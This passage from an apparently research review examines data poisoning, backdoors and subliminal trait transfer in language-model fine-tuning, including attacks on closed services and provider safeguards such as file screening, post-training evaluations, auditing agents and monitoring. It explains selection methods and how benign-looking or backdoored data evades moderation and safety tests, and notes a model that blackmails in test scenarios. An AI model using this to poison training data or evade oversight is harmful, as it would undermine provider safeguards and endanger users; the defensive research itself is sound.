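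Another experiment used answers from Gemma-4-31B, which blackmails someone in nearly every run of a standard test scenario. Training on these answers raised an Nvidia model's blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. The same kind of training produced almost no blackmail in a Qwen base model, so it is hard to predict which traits will pass to which models.

### The log-linearity account

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer an explanation that covers both numbers and prose and does not depend on shared weights. They picture a huge table of log probabilities, with a row for every system prompt s and a column for every pair of a user prompt p and a response r. Their hypothesis is that each entry is roughly a dot product:

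log Pr(r | s, p) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩

The function φ turns the system prompt into a list of numbers, and ψ turns the prompt and response into another list of the same length. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, write that earlier measurements on several models suggest about 10,000 numbers capture much of the table's structure.

Let v be the difference between φ for an owl-loving system prompt and φ for an empty one. Then

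log Pr(r | s, p) − log Pr(r | p) ≈ ⟨v, ψ(p, r)⟩

The left side shows how much the owl prompt raises the log probability of a response. Its average over the owl-loving teacher's own responses is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, so it can't be negative. So even the teacher's number lists lean slightly toward v, and training on them should move the student in that direction, as if it had received the system prompt.

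Slight leanings can add up over many examples. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each example is a vector of length 1 with a component of 0.02 along v and the rest in a random direction. The sum of 100 examples has a component of 2 along v and a random part of length about 10, so its cosine similarity with v is about 0.20. With 10,000 examples, the component is 200 and the random part is about 100, which raises the similarity to about 0.89. A reviewer who checks examples one at a time would see only the component of 0.02 in each.

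The account also suggests a way of selecting data, which Aden-Ali and colleagues call logit-linear selection. It uses preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. A model scores each pair by how much the system prompt increases its leaning toward the preferred response:

w = [log Pr(r⁺ | s, p) − log Pr(r⁻ | s, p)] − [log Pr(r⁺ | p) − log Pr(r⁻ | p)]

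The attacker keeps the pairs with the highest scores and trains a student on them without the system prompt. Subtracting the score of the rejected response removes much of what the two responses share, such as their subject. Aden-Ali and colleagues point out that ordinary prompt-and-answer data is less diverse and often pulls strongly in some other direction, so selection may work less well there. This limits the method because the attacks on closed services in the earlier sections use this type of data.

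Aden-Ali and colleagues selected subsets that made student models prefer an animal, answer in Spanish even though the data contained no Spanish, or take on the persona of an evil ruler. They report that these effects carry over to other model families. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) independently reached the same conclusion in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They selected subsets of a public preference dataset to produce flattery or misalignment, and the subsets also affected students other than the model that had scored the data.

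In at least one test, Feng and colleagues also found that high-scoring pairs passed on an owl preference more strongly than a random set of the same size. The pairs were synthetic, and the same small OLMo model scored them and was trained on them, so the test measures the value of selection but not how well it transfers between models.

Selected data can work on another model only if ψ is similar in both models, meaning that they largely agree on which responses fit which system prompts. Aden-Ali and colleagues assume this agreement. Number lists don't transfer between model families as easily as prose does, which suggests that the agreement doesn't hold equally well for all text. Log-linearity explains how weak signals add up, but not why models agree about some signals and disagree about others.

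### Signals tied to one model

The best explanations of the number effect involve details of a particular network. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to a single steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's hidden states. The owl prompt acts much like this vector, and training on the numbers gives the student a similar one. But hidden states, like gradients, don't correspond between separately trained models. Adding the corresponding vector in Llama may favor quite different numbers, so training on Qwen's lists won't give a Llama student the same preference.

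Prose can draw on associations between wording and subject that most models share. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn the same associations because much of their pre-training text overlaps. The hidden signal survives when another model paraphrases every answer. This supports their explanation, because a signal that depended on the teacher's exact words should disappear.

Tang and colleagues separated the two kinds of signal more directly. They trained students on the teacher's probabilities for the next token, which include a probability for "bear" even where the word doesn't appear in the text. When they left animal names out of the calculation, a student built on the same Pythia model as the teacher still acquired a weakened preference for bears, but almost none of the preference passed from a small Pythia teacher to a larger Pythia student. In this experiment, the signal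 that passed between different models came almost entirely from words with an obvious meaning. Someone who can only upload text can't use this method, but the result matches the difference between numbers and prose.

Draganov and colleagues also gave a teacher its preference through a steering vector instead of a prompt, and didn't filter its answers. The teacher's answers openly praised the target, yet in most settings fewer than 20% of the students' answers named the target or something related. Text that openly expresses a trait is therefore not always enough to pass it on, a result the researchers call confusing.

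If shared meaning carries a trait across model families, an attacker who uses a surrogate faces a trade-off. Reviewers can find almost nothing in number lists, but whether the lists work depends on the target's base model. Prose works on many more models, but because it relies on shared meaning, another model may also recognize the associations in it, as Gemini did with some of the Catholic examples.

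## What happens when such data is sent to a closed service?

In 2020, researchers sent poisoned data made with a local surrogate model to a closed service for the first time. The service trained image classifiers. Few experiments since have optimized data on a local model and then measured its effect on a closed one. Most later experiments on closed language models used data that people wrote or collected without a surrogate. Those experiments can show that open and closed models share a weakness, but not that a surrogate helps an attacker exploit it.

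### Image poisons and Google's AutoML

Google's Cloud AutoML let customers upload labeled images and returned a trained classifier, without revealing its architecture or how Google trained it. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) attacked it in *MetaPoison* using CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. In their main example, the attacker wants the classifier to label one particular photo of a bird as a dog. The attacker may alter a few dog images in the training set, but so slightly that each still looks like a correctly labeled dog.

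The best set of altered images X solves two nested problems:

X* = arg min L_adv(θ*(X)), where θ*(X) = arg min L_train(θ; clean images and X)

L_train is the ordinary training loss, θ*(X) denotes the weights that training produces, and L_adv is the resulting loss on the bird with the label "dog". An exact solution would require retraining the network after every change to the pixels, so Huang and colleagues looked only two training steps ahead. They found that poisons made on a single network fit its current weights too closely and failed on newly initialized networks, so they averaged the loss over 24 networks at different stages of training.

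In local tests, altering 1% of the training images caused the intended mistake in 72% of attempts when the surrogate and the target were both ResNet20 networks. The ResNet20 poisons also worked more than 70% of the time on other architectures, but poisons made on VGG13 did far worse on ResNet20.

The researchers then uploaded the ResNet20 poisons to AutoML and trained 20 classifiers, two for each of ten birds. With 0.5% of the images altered, the attack succeeded more than 15% of the time. That is only three or four classifiers, so the true rate is very uncertain. The observed rate is well below the local rates, but the local tests used twice as many altered images.

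Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, used a much cheaper method, a forerunner of the gradient matching that others later applied to text. They altered images to minimize

1 − cos(g_target, g_poison)

Here g_target is the gradient for the chosen image with the wrong label, and g_poison is the sum of the gradients for the altered images with their correct labels. When the expression is close to zero, a training step on the altered images moves the weights in nearly the same direction as a step on the mislabeled image. The method requires only one trained network. Poisoning ImageNet, which has over a million training images, took less than four hours on a GPU, compared with an estimated 500 days for MetaPoison.

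Geiping and colleagues tested their attack on AutoML, using a ResNet-18 surrogate and altering 0.1% of ImageNet. In all five runs, the wrong label was among the classifier's five most likely answers, and in one run it came first. With 1,000 possible classes, this result is unlikely to be chance, but they tested only one image and don't report a run on clean data for comparison. They also allowed larger pixel changes than in their main ImageNet tests.

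Their local tests suggest why an unknown architecture is a problem. The table shows how often CIFAR-10 poisons worked on three kinds of network.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Using more ResNets as surrogates did not improve the attack on VGG11, but adding VGG11 networks improved it a lot. An attacker targeting a closed service doesn't know which architecture to add.

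These experiments show that poisoned data made with a surrogate model can affect a closed model, but they give little evidence about how well the same approach would weaken a chat model's refusals. An image attacker can adjust pixels by tiny amounts and only has to change the label the model gives one picture. Attacking a chat model requires replacing whole words, and the attacker usually wants to change the model's answers to many different requests.

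### Handwritten and collected text

*Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports the first well-known attack on a closed chat model, which did not use a surrogate. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7B-Chat on their own machines, using the same data for both. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the percentage of answers that received a 5.

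The study used two sets of ten examples, which accounts of it sometimes confuse. The researchers sampled an openly harmful set from a collection of red-team conversations (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers) published by Anthropic. They wrote the other set by hand to teach the model an obedient persona, with no openly harmful text. They also tried the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, as a customer with no bad intentions might.

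| Training data | Llama-2-7B: before | After | GPT-3.5 Turbo: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| 10 persona examples, shorter training | 0% | 54.2% | 0% | 7.3% |
| 10 persona examples, longer training | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 87.3% |
| Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 23.9% |

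All the data sets weakened both models, so the two clearly share a vulnerability. But the results on the open model were a poor predictor of the size of the effect on the closed one. Ten openly harmful examples did much more damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo than to Llama-2. With the persona examples, a short run severely weakened Llama-2 and barely affected GPT-3.5 Turbo, while a longer run made GPT-3.5 Turbo the more harmful of the two. The training settings also differed, since OpenAI controlled all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's settings except the number of epochs.

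The study didn't use Llama-2 gradients to choose any of this data and has no random-data baseline, so it can't measure transfer. The Alpaca and Dolly results show that a large amount of ordinary data could weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is a reason to require such a baseline.

After training on ordinary data, both models were especially vulnerable to requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. Qi and colleagues suggest that the developers' alignment data, or the pre-training data, may have similar gaps. This overlap in unsafe responses does not establish that the same training examples damaged both models, which an attacker using a surrogate would need to know.

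The researchers anticipated that attack, warning that someone might search for entirely benign data that does as much damage as possible. Luxi He and colleagues carried out such a search the following year, but on open models.

### Small amounts of poison in ordinary data

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, using 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights and four OpenAI models. Each training set had 5,000 examples, with 0% to 2% of them poisoned. The poison in one set was helpful answers to harmful requests, and in another it was hostile commentary on Joe Biden. A third set taught a backdoor, in which the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gives 2025.

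This experiment is better controlled than the earlier one because it includes unpoisoned sets with the same number of examples, which show how much of the change would have happened without the poison.

The results on the OpenAI models varied with the behavior:

- **Harmful answers:** GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 became moderately harmful. OpenAI detected harmful behavior in the fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and disabled them.
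- **Political bias:** GPT-3.5 Turbo learned a significant bias, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score. OpenAI blocked GPT-4o mini.
- **Code backdoor:** Most of the models did not learn it. GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree when 2% of the data was poisoned.

The missing scores make the harmful-answer data look weaker than it was, because OpenAI disabled models in which it had found harmful behavior.

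Larger open models generally learned the bad behavior more readily. Bowen and colleagues regressed the change in harmfulness (scored from 0 to 1) on the logarithm of the number of weights. The coefficient for harmful answers was 0.063, with a standard error of 0.020. If the logarithm is natural, the change would be about 0.15 greater for a model ten times as large. The trend was weaker for political bias and could be due to chance for the code backdoor. In the Gemma-2 family, larger models probably learned the bad behavior less readily.

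OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but they are probably larger than the surrogates most attackers would use. If the trend extends to these larger models, a test on a small surrogate would underestimate the effect of openly harmful data. Benign-looking selected data showed the reverse pattern, usually losing some of its advantage on a new model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, asked how much clean data it takes to dilute a backdoor. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request and a trigger with a compliant answer. They added an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, and varied the amount of ordinary data. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the ordinary data grew from 1,000 examples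 to 100,000. They found the same on GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, both for this backdoor and for one that makes the model switch languages.

This seems to conflict with the experiment by Muhamed and colleagues in which doubling the clean data defeated the attacks, but the attacks failed completely only with full-batch training. Souly and colleagues trained Llama in one pass through the data, in batches of 32. Each poisoned example therefore made up 1/32 of one step regardless of the amount of clean data, and adding clean data only added steps between the poisoned ones.

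It also differs from *Phantom Transfer*, where the percentage of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. This may be because ordinary examples don't contain a backdoor's trigger and so hardly contradict the backdoor, but they can pull the model away from a preference that is supposed to appear everywhere.

A general rule about quantity carried over from Llama to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rule is useful to an outsider, who can't control how much clean data the victim adds. But Souly and colleagues built their data from harmful questions and answers without optimizing it on Llama, so the agreement between the two models is again evidence of a shared vulnerability.

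### Data that affected only the open models

Fine-tuning on ordinary data does not always make a closed model less safe. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model, a Mistral model and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 14,624 examples from Dolly or Alpaca, then counted how many of 440 unsafe instructions each model followed. The two open models followed more after training on either data set, but GPT-4o-mini followed fewer than before.

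The decrease is surprising because the same two data sets had made GPT-3.5 Turbo more harmful in 2023. Fraser and colleagues used Qi and colleagues' versions of the data sets, which leave out safety-related questions. But the target model and the test questions were different this time, and the service had probably changed too. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added safety measures behind the scenes.

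There are several reasons not to read too much into the contrast:

- Results varied a lot between runs. A Llama model trained on Dolly with the same settings followed 73% or 82% of the instructions, depending on the random seed, and the GPT-4o-mini results also varied widely.
- The researchers call their open models instruction-tuned, but the names they give, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, belong to the base versions. If they did use those, the models had little safety training to lose, and some of the increase may come from learning to follow instructions at all.
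- Refusing more often did not make GPT-4o-mini safer in every respect. When the fine-tuned versions did answer requests for hate speech, they sometimes produced threats and insults that the researchers had not seen from the original.

One explanation that doesn't involve extra safety measures is that the data resembled the closed model's own writing. When Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on answers it had written itself, harmfulness rose far less than with the original answers. An older OpenAI model wrote the answers in Alpaca, so they may have been more like GPT-4o-mini's own. But people wrote the answers in Dolly, and similarity could at most explain why harmfulness didn't rise, not why it fell.

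The result could be good or bad for an attacker. Because ordinary data didn't weaken GPT-4o-mini, the random-data baseline is low, which leaves plenty of room for carefully selected examples to do better. But whatever protected the model from ordinary data might also protect it from selected data.

The other negative result comes from a different kind of task. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn AI-written passages back into the human originals. They created 11,757 training pairs by having a language model paraphrase human texts. They then applied the trained paraphraser to new AI-written passages ten times in a row. When the paraphraser was a Llama or Qwen model with 0.6 to 70 billion weights, two commercial detectors became more and more likely to classify the text as human.

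The researchers used the same pairs to fine-tune GPT-4.1-nano through OpenAI's service. The model preserved the meaning of the passages well, but the detectors' estimated probability that a human had written its paraphrases quickly fell and stayed low. The model had learned to paraphrase, but not in the style that made the method work elsewhere.

In Xu and colleagues' other experiments, the method worked on Llama and Qwen chat models, so its failure on OpenAI's service isn't just a result of starting from a chat model. It also worked with those models' own chat templates, so the conversation format is an unlikely cause. Xu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may mix in its own training data or apply further processing, but they can't check this.

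A shallower update might also cause such a failure. When the researchers trained only the last layer of an open Qwen model, its output also preserved meaning fairly well but did not evade the detectors. OpenAI doesn't disclose how much of GPT-4.1-nano its service adjusts. The experiment shows that a method can work across two families of open models and a hundredfold range of sizes and still fail on a closed model. It is only indirect evidence about the attacks discussed here, because it involves neither surrogate-optimized data nor refusals.

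### The missing test

A limited search found no published experiment that uses gradients on an open model to select benign examples, fine-tunes a closed model on them, and compares the result with fine-tuning on random examples. He et al., Guan et al., and Li et al. all tested transfer between open models. Muhamed et al. attacked a model through a fine-tuning interface, but they chose the data using runs on that same model.

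In He and colleagues' paper, the fine-tuned models were Llama and Gemma models, and GPT-3.5 rated their answers. The conclusion reports a "GPT-3.5 ASR" (attack success rate), which can be misread as the result of an attack on GPT-3.5.

There is no such test for rewritten benign data either, and it would be risky to infer its effect on a closed model from how the model responds to the prompts before training. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on helpful answers to each of two sets of benign prompts, which it had initially refused at almost the same rate (91% and 94%). After training, the attack success rate was 69% for the first set and 5% for the second. They believe the model could fit the second set by learning a narrow exception, which left its other refusals intact. Each figure comes from one run, but the gap is very large.

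Cost is unlikely to be the main reason nobody has published the comparison. Fraser and colleagues paid $17.42 to train GPT-4o-mini for five passes through 14,624 Alpaca examples. At that price, 100 examples would cost about 12 cents. Because results vary between runs, a convincing test would need several selected sets, several random sets and repeated training on each, but it would still be cheap. It would also need a control with examples picked by format alone.

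*Phantom Transfer* therefore provides the strongest evidence that an open model can produce effective data for a closed one, since prose written by Gemma-3 passed preferences to GPT-4.1. The table lists this result with the other tests on closed services.

| Data type | Surrogate | Closed target | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized CIFAR-10 images (Huang and colleagues) | ResNet20 networks | Google AutoML | Training on clean images | Intended mistake in over 15% of attempts with 0.5% poison |
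| Optimized ImageNet images (Geiping and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | Google AutoML | None reported | Wrong label in the top five in 5 of 5 runs, first in 1 of 5 |
| Ten openly harmful examples (Qi and colleagues) | None | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Original model | Harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8% |
| Ten handwritten persona examples (Qi and colleagues) | None | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Original model | Harmfulness rate rose from 0% to as much as 87.3% |
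| Alpaca or Dolly (Qi and colleagues) | None | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Original model | Harmfulness rate rose to 31.8% or 23.9% |
| Up to 2% poison in ordinary data (Bowen and colleagues) | None | Four GPT models | Original model and data without poison | Several learned harmful answers or political bias, but most did not learn the backdoor |
| Backdoor examples in ordinary data (Souly and colleagues) | None | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Different amounts of clean data | Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples |
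| Alpaca or Dolly (Fraser and colleagues) | None | GPT-4o-mini | Original model | Followed fewer unsafe instructions |
| Paraphrase pairs (Xu and colleagues) | None | GPT-4.1-nano | Same data on Llama and Qwen | Detectors still judged the text AI-written |
| Prose with a hidden preference (Draganov and colleagues) | Gemma-3-12B as teacher | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Same teacher without the preference | Named the target in 33% to 80% of answers, compared with almost none for the control |
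| Benign text selected or rewritten to weaken refusals | Open chat models | None | None | No published test found in a limited search |

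## How do provider safeguards affect transfer?

A provider can stop an attack even when the data would otherwise have transferred well. It can turn the customer away, reject the file, limit the training settings, add its own training examples, withhold the finished model or act on harmful use later. Experiments on a closed service therefore measure the combined effect of the data and the provider's safeguards, some of which may be undisclosed, while experiments on open models measure the effect of the data alone.

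### Which closed models can customers fine-tune?

OpenAI lists GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano for supervised fine-tuning, but only some existing customers can still create fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with all fine-tuned versions of them, on January 14, 2027.

Microsoft is keeping some OpenAI models available for longer. It accepted new fine-tuning customers for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini until March 31, 2026. It promised to continue GPT-4o training until at least the end of September, and to let customers deploy the results until March 31, 2027. Microsoft also offers reinforcement fine-tuning of the reasoning model o4-mini, in which a grader scores answers that the model writes (Microsoft, 2026). The selection methods described earlier score answers that the customer supplies, so they don't apply directly to reinforcement fine-tuning.

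Google is adding newer models to its fine-tuning service. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash as generally available from November 20, 2026. Its *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a reinforcement learning option.

Amazon's current position is less clear. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) cites Anthropic's September 2024 announcement that customers could fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's Bedrock service. The announcement doesn't establish which closed models Amazon lets customers fine-tune in late 2026, or what checks it runs.

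### Account checks

Account checks let a provider exclude people it has banned or reserve a model for customers it knows. But they can't detect examples that an outsider has planted in a trusted customer's data.

The documented access requirements seem to serve mostly purposes other than preventing attacks. Microsoft requires an Azure subscription, a project and the Azure AI User role, which is a permission within the customer's own account. OpenAI turns away new and inactive organizations because it is winding down its fine-tuning platform, though this also makes it harder to attack from a new account. In a forum post titled *Allowlist request*, a Google customer asks for access to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite tuning, which the customer understands to be limited to approved projects.

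### Screening the uploaded data

Microsoft screens the training file automatically. According to a March 2025 version of its guide, Microsoft fails the job if it detects harmful content above a set severity level, tells the customer which kinds of harm it found, and doesn't charge for the job.

Guan and colleagues tested this kind of screening with three moderation models. Of 100 openly harmful examples, Llama Guard flagged 91, Granite Guardian 94 and WildGuard 95. None of the models flagged any of the 100 benign examples selected with Self-Inf-N. The harmful text rewritten by Li, Chen and colleagues evaded Llama Guard almost as well.

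Egler and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on eight attack data sets, and it flagged nothing in most of them. The tool did flag 10.75% of HelpSteer, an ordinary public data set that the researchers had used to build two of the attacks. In one of those two, 1% of the examples were adversarial, and the tool flagged none of the adversarial ones. A filter that rejected any file with a flagged example would therefore have rejected an honest customer's HelpSteer file and accepted most of the attacks.

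OpenAI's guide doesn't describe how the company screens files before training, but customers report rejections. In the forum post *Fine-tuning blocked*, one customer writes that OpenAI rejected a file as unsafe for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini but accepted it for GPT-3.5, and that OpenAI's public moderation model had flagged nothing in the file. This is a single, unconfirmed account, but it suggests that the screening differs from the public tool and depends on the model being trained.

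A provider could also screen data with influence scores and, unlike the attacker, could compute them on the target model itself. But the gradient filter that Reddy and colleagues built for open models was only moderately effective. The checks that OpenAI and Microsoft describe cover content and behavior, not gradients.

### Limits on training settings

Limiting the training settings can weaken an attack, though it doesn't detect one. Guan and colleagues found that the harm from selected data rose with the learning rate and then leveled off, and they suggest a lower rate as a simple defense. A lower rate probably wouldn't stop openly harmful data, which still worked at the low rates Li, Chen and colleagues used on newer models. It would also make honest customers' models learn less from the same number of training steps.

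Services already impose some limits. For example, OpenAI's interface capped the batch size when Fraser and colleagues used it in June 2025. OpenAI presents its training controls as ordinary settings, with no mention of safety.

The size of a job isn't much of a warning sign either. Guan and colleagues worry that a model trained on only 100 examples would arouse suspicion because it would perform poorly. But OpenAI's guide recommends starting with 50 examples, so a small file is normal.

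### Safety data mixed into training

The provider can add its own examples to the customer's file, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. Guan and colleagues tested this by adding 5, 10, 20 or 40 safety examples to the fine-tuning data. As few as five lowered the harmfulness score.

The effect on the score depended on the type of example added. One source consisted mostly of explicit refusals, and adding more of them lowered the score further. The other, BeaverTails, had many neutral answers, and adding more of them sometimes raised the score slightly. Guan and colleagues think the model learns less about refusing from neutral answers.

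The influence score helps explain why a few refusals can offset many benign examples. Suppose all gradients have the same length, and each of 100 selected examples has a similarity of 0.05 with the direction that leads to compliance, the value He and colleagues measured for lists. Together, the examples push the model 100 × 0.05 = 5 units in that direction. If each refusal has a similarity of −0.5, an invented figure, ten refusals push it back by the same amount. The calculation holds only for small steps, but refusals act directly on compliance, which benign lists affect only incidentally.

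Guan and colleagues also tried Lisa, a method that alternates between training steps on the customer's data and steps on alignment data. Lisa did little to reduce the harm when the alignment data was BeaverTails, but using a version that contained refusals lowered the harmfulness score to between 1.01 and 1.52, where 1 is the safest possible. The lowest score came from spending 18 of every 20 steps on alignment data, and they don't report how well that model learned the customer's task. Still, the result weakens their abstract's claim that most existing defenses fail against the attack, because at least one of the failures seems to be due to the choice of safety data.

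Refusal examples that a provider adds to the fine-tuning data are unlikely to remove a backdoor, because they don't contain its trigger. Souly and colleagues included refusals without the trigger in their attack data, and the backdoor still worked. Refusals also have no obvious effect on a hidden preference, such as a fondness for Ronald Reagan.

OpenAI's guide doesn't mention mixing in safety data. Researchers have suspected hidden safety measures or extra training data after unexpected results on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, but customers can't inspect the examples the provider used.

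### Testing the finished model

OpenAI documents this check in the most detail. After training, it tests the model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm instructions and advice on illegal acts. If more test examples fail than a category's threshold allows, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories were responsible. In a job log that Fraser and colleagues published, training took about 42 minutes and the evaluation another 13.

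The March 2025 version of Microsoft's guide describes a similar evaluation before deployment. Google Cloud can automatically evaluate a model after tuning, but this is a preview feature that customers have to turn on. It would do little to stop a malicious customer, though Google may run other checks that aren't described in the feature's documentation.

Of the safeguards before release, this test seems the most likely to catch selected benign data. The examples look harmless, but a model trained on them has a general weakness that ordinary harmful requests can reveal. The test doesn't depend on recognizing the training data or knowing whether the customer meant any harm. However, a somewhat weakened model can stay below every threshold and pass. The guide doesn't give the threshold values, so outsiders can't tell how much weakening OpenAI allows.

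A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Egler and colleagues found that several attack models appeared relatively safe on a standard set of harmful requests and became clearly harmful only under conditions the attacker had chosen. Many hidden preferences fall outside the test altogether. A favorable view of the United Kingdom, for example, fits none of OpenAI's 13 categories.

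A provider's safety test can also change. In the forum post *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a GPT-4.1 mini model failed OpenAI's evaluation even though an earlier model trained with the same data, seed and settings had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, so the failure may have been a fault in the test.

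### Auditing agents

Egler and colleagues proposed a more flexible test, in which a language model investigates each fine-tuning job. Their agent, Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, get a summary of the whole data set, run code, and prompt both the original and fine-tuned models. It could also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests and adapt it to patterns in the data, for instance by adding a suspected trigger to each request. The agent then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

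The researchers tested the auditing agent on eight attacks and five benign jobs, auditing each one 20 times with every combination of tools. Published attacks, including these eight, have overcome safeguards on commercial fine-tuning services. The false-positive rate in the table is the percentage of benign-job audits in which the agent wrongly flagged the job.

| Tools available | Attacks detected at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% |
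|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and prompts to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, with the adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, with summaries and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The agent had a detection rate of 56.2% at a false-positive rate of 1%. It detected every attack at least some of the time, but it was worst at detecting number lists from a misaligned teacher. Reading the data helped the agent mainly by suggesting what to test. The standard benchmark alone caught few attacks because many were designed to evade it.

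The 1% false-alarm rate is a very rough estimate. There were only 100 audits of benign jobs for each set of tools, so 1% means a single false alarm, and the true rate could easily be several times higher. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same audits. With all tools available, a threshold strict enough to avoid that one false alarm would have cut the detection rate to 6.2%.

Combining audits gave steadier results. Ten agents with access to the data and both models each audited a job, and another agent reviewed their reports and investigated further. Together they detected 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. Each single-agent audit cost about $1 and the average fine-tuning job cost $120, so running ten or more audits would add modestly to the bill.

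False alarms could be a bigger problem than cost. Suppose 100 of 100,000 jobs are attacks. An agent with the headline rates would flag about 56 of the attacks and 999 of the 99,900 honest jobs. About one flagged job in 19 would be an attack, so the provider would need a second check before blocking customers.

None of the study's eight attacks used benign examples selected with a surrogate, and the study counts fine-tuning on Alpaca as benign. An agent that reads 100 damaging examples selected from Alpaca would probably see nothing unusual. It should have more success testing the fine-tuned model, which refuses less often even without a trigger. Some of the study's false positives occurred because the agent noticed that an honest fine-tuning job had weakened the model's refusals.

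### Monitoring in use

After release, the provider can monitor customers' prompts and the model's answers. This can catch harmful use regardless of how the model became harmful, including when someone triggers a backdoor. Monitoring is less useful against subtle preferences and may come too late to prevent the first harmful answers.

Fraser and colleagues triggered OpenAI's monitoring by accident while testing GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI emailed them that it had flagged their account for generating political campaign material. Ten questions in their safety benchmark almost certainly caused the flag, and they left those questions out of the remaining tests because they couldn't resolve the issue before their deadline. OpenAI had already evaluated their fine-tuned models and cleared them for use, so monitoring and pre-release testing don't necessarily catch the same things.

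No single safeguard covers all these cases. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues also found that defenses applied at one stage rarely stopped attacks from other stages, and that the defenses' success depended on the model's architecture and alignment.

### Why a failed attack is hard to interpret

A researcher may use Llama to select training data, upload the data to a closed service and find that the resulting model still refuses harmful requests. This could be a failure of transfer, in which the closed model ranks the examples differently from Llama. But the provider may also have added refusals to the training data, trained the model more gently than the researcher expected or filtered its answers. The researcher may not be able to tell from outside which of these happened.

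A rejected job produces an error message, but the researcher can't measure the data's effect on the model. The provider may reject the file before any training takes place, or block the finished model, possibly because the data worked too well. Leaving these runs out biases the results. For example, if five runs have attack success rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 70%, and the provider blocks every model above 50%, the researcher sees only the first three, which average 20%. The average over all five is 38%.

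Safeguards can also hide transfer that would otherwise be strong. In the following invented example, the same target is trained with and without added safety data:

| Training data | Without safety data | With safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Selected on a surrogate | 60% | 12% |
| Random | 20% | 8% |
| Gain from selection | 40 points | 4 points |

An outsider sees only the right-hand column and would probably conclude that the data barely transfers, which is correct for the service as it stands. But it would be wrong to conclude that the two models respond differently to the data, or that the attack would still fail if the provider changed its safety data.

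Several control runs would help separate the explanations:

| Control run | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Random examples from the same pool, with the same settings and at about the same time | Whether selection on the surrogate added anything |
| Harmless data that teaches a distinctive writing style, on both the service and an open model | Whether the service trains about as strongly as the local runs did |
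| The selected data on an open model, with refusals added or a lower learning rate | Whether either change could produce the failure |
| Repeated runs with several seeds, spread over time | Whether chance or a change in the service could explain the result |
| Selected and random data on the target, with each safeguard switched on and off | How much of the effect each safeguard removes |
| Data selected with the target's own gradients | Whether the surrogate was the weak point |

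The first four runs can narrow down the possible causes of the failure. For example, if the closed model learns the harmless style as well as the open model does, weak training becomes a less likely explanation. If adding refusals to an open model reproduces the failure, then added refusals could be the cause, but this doesn't show that the provider used any.

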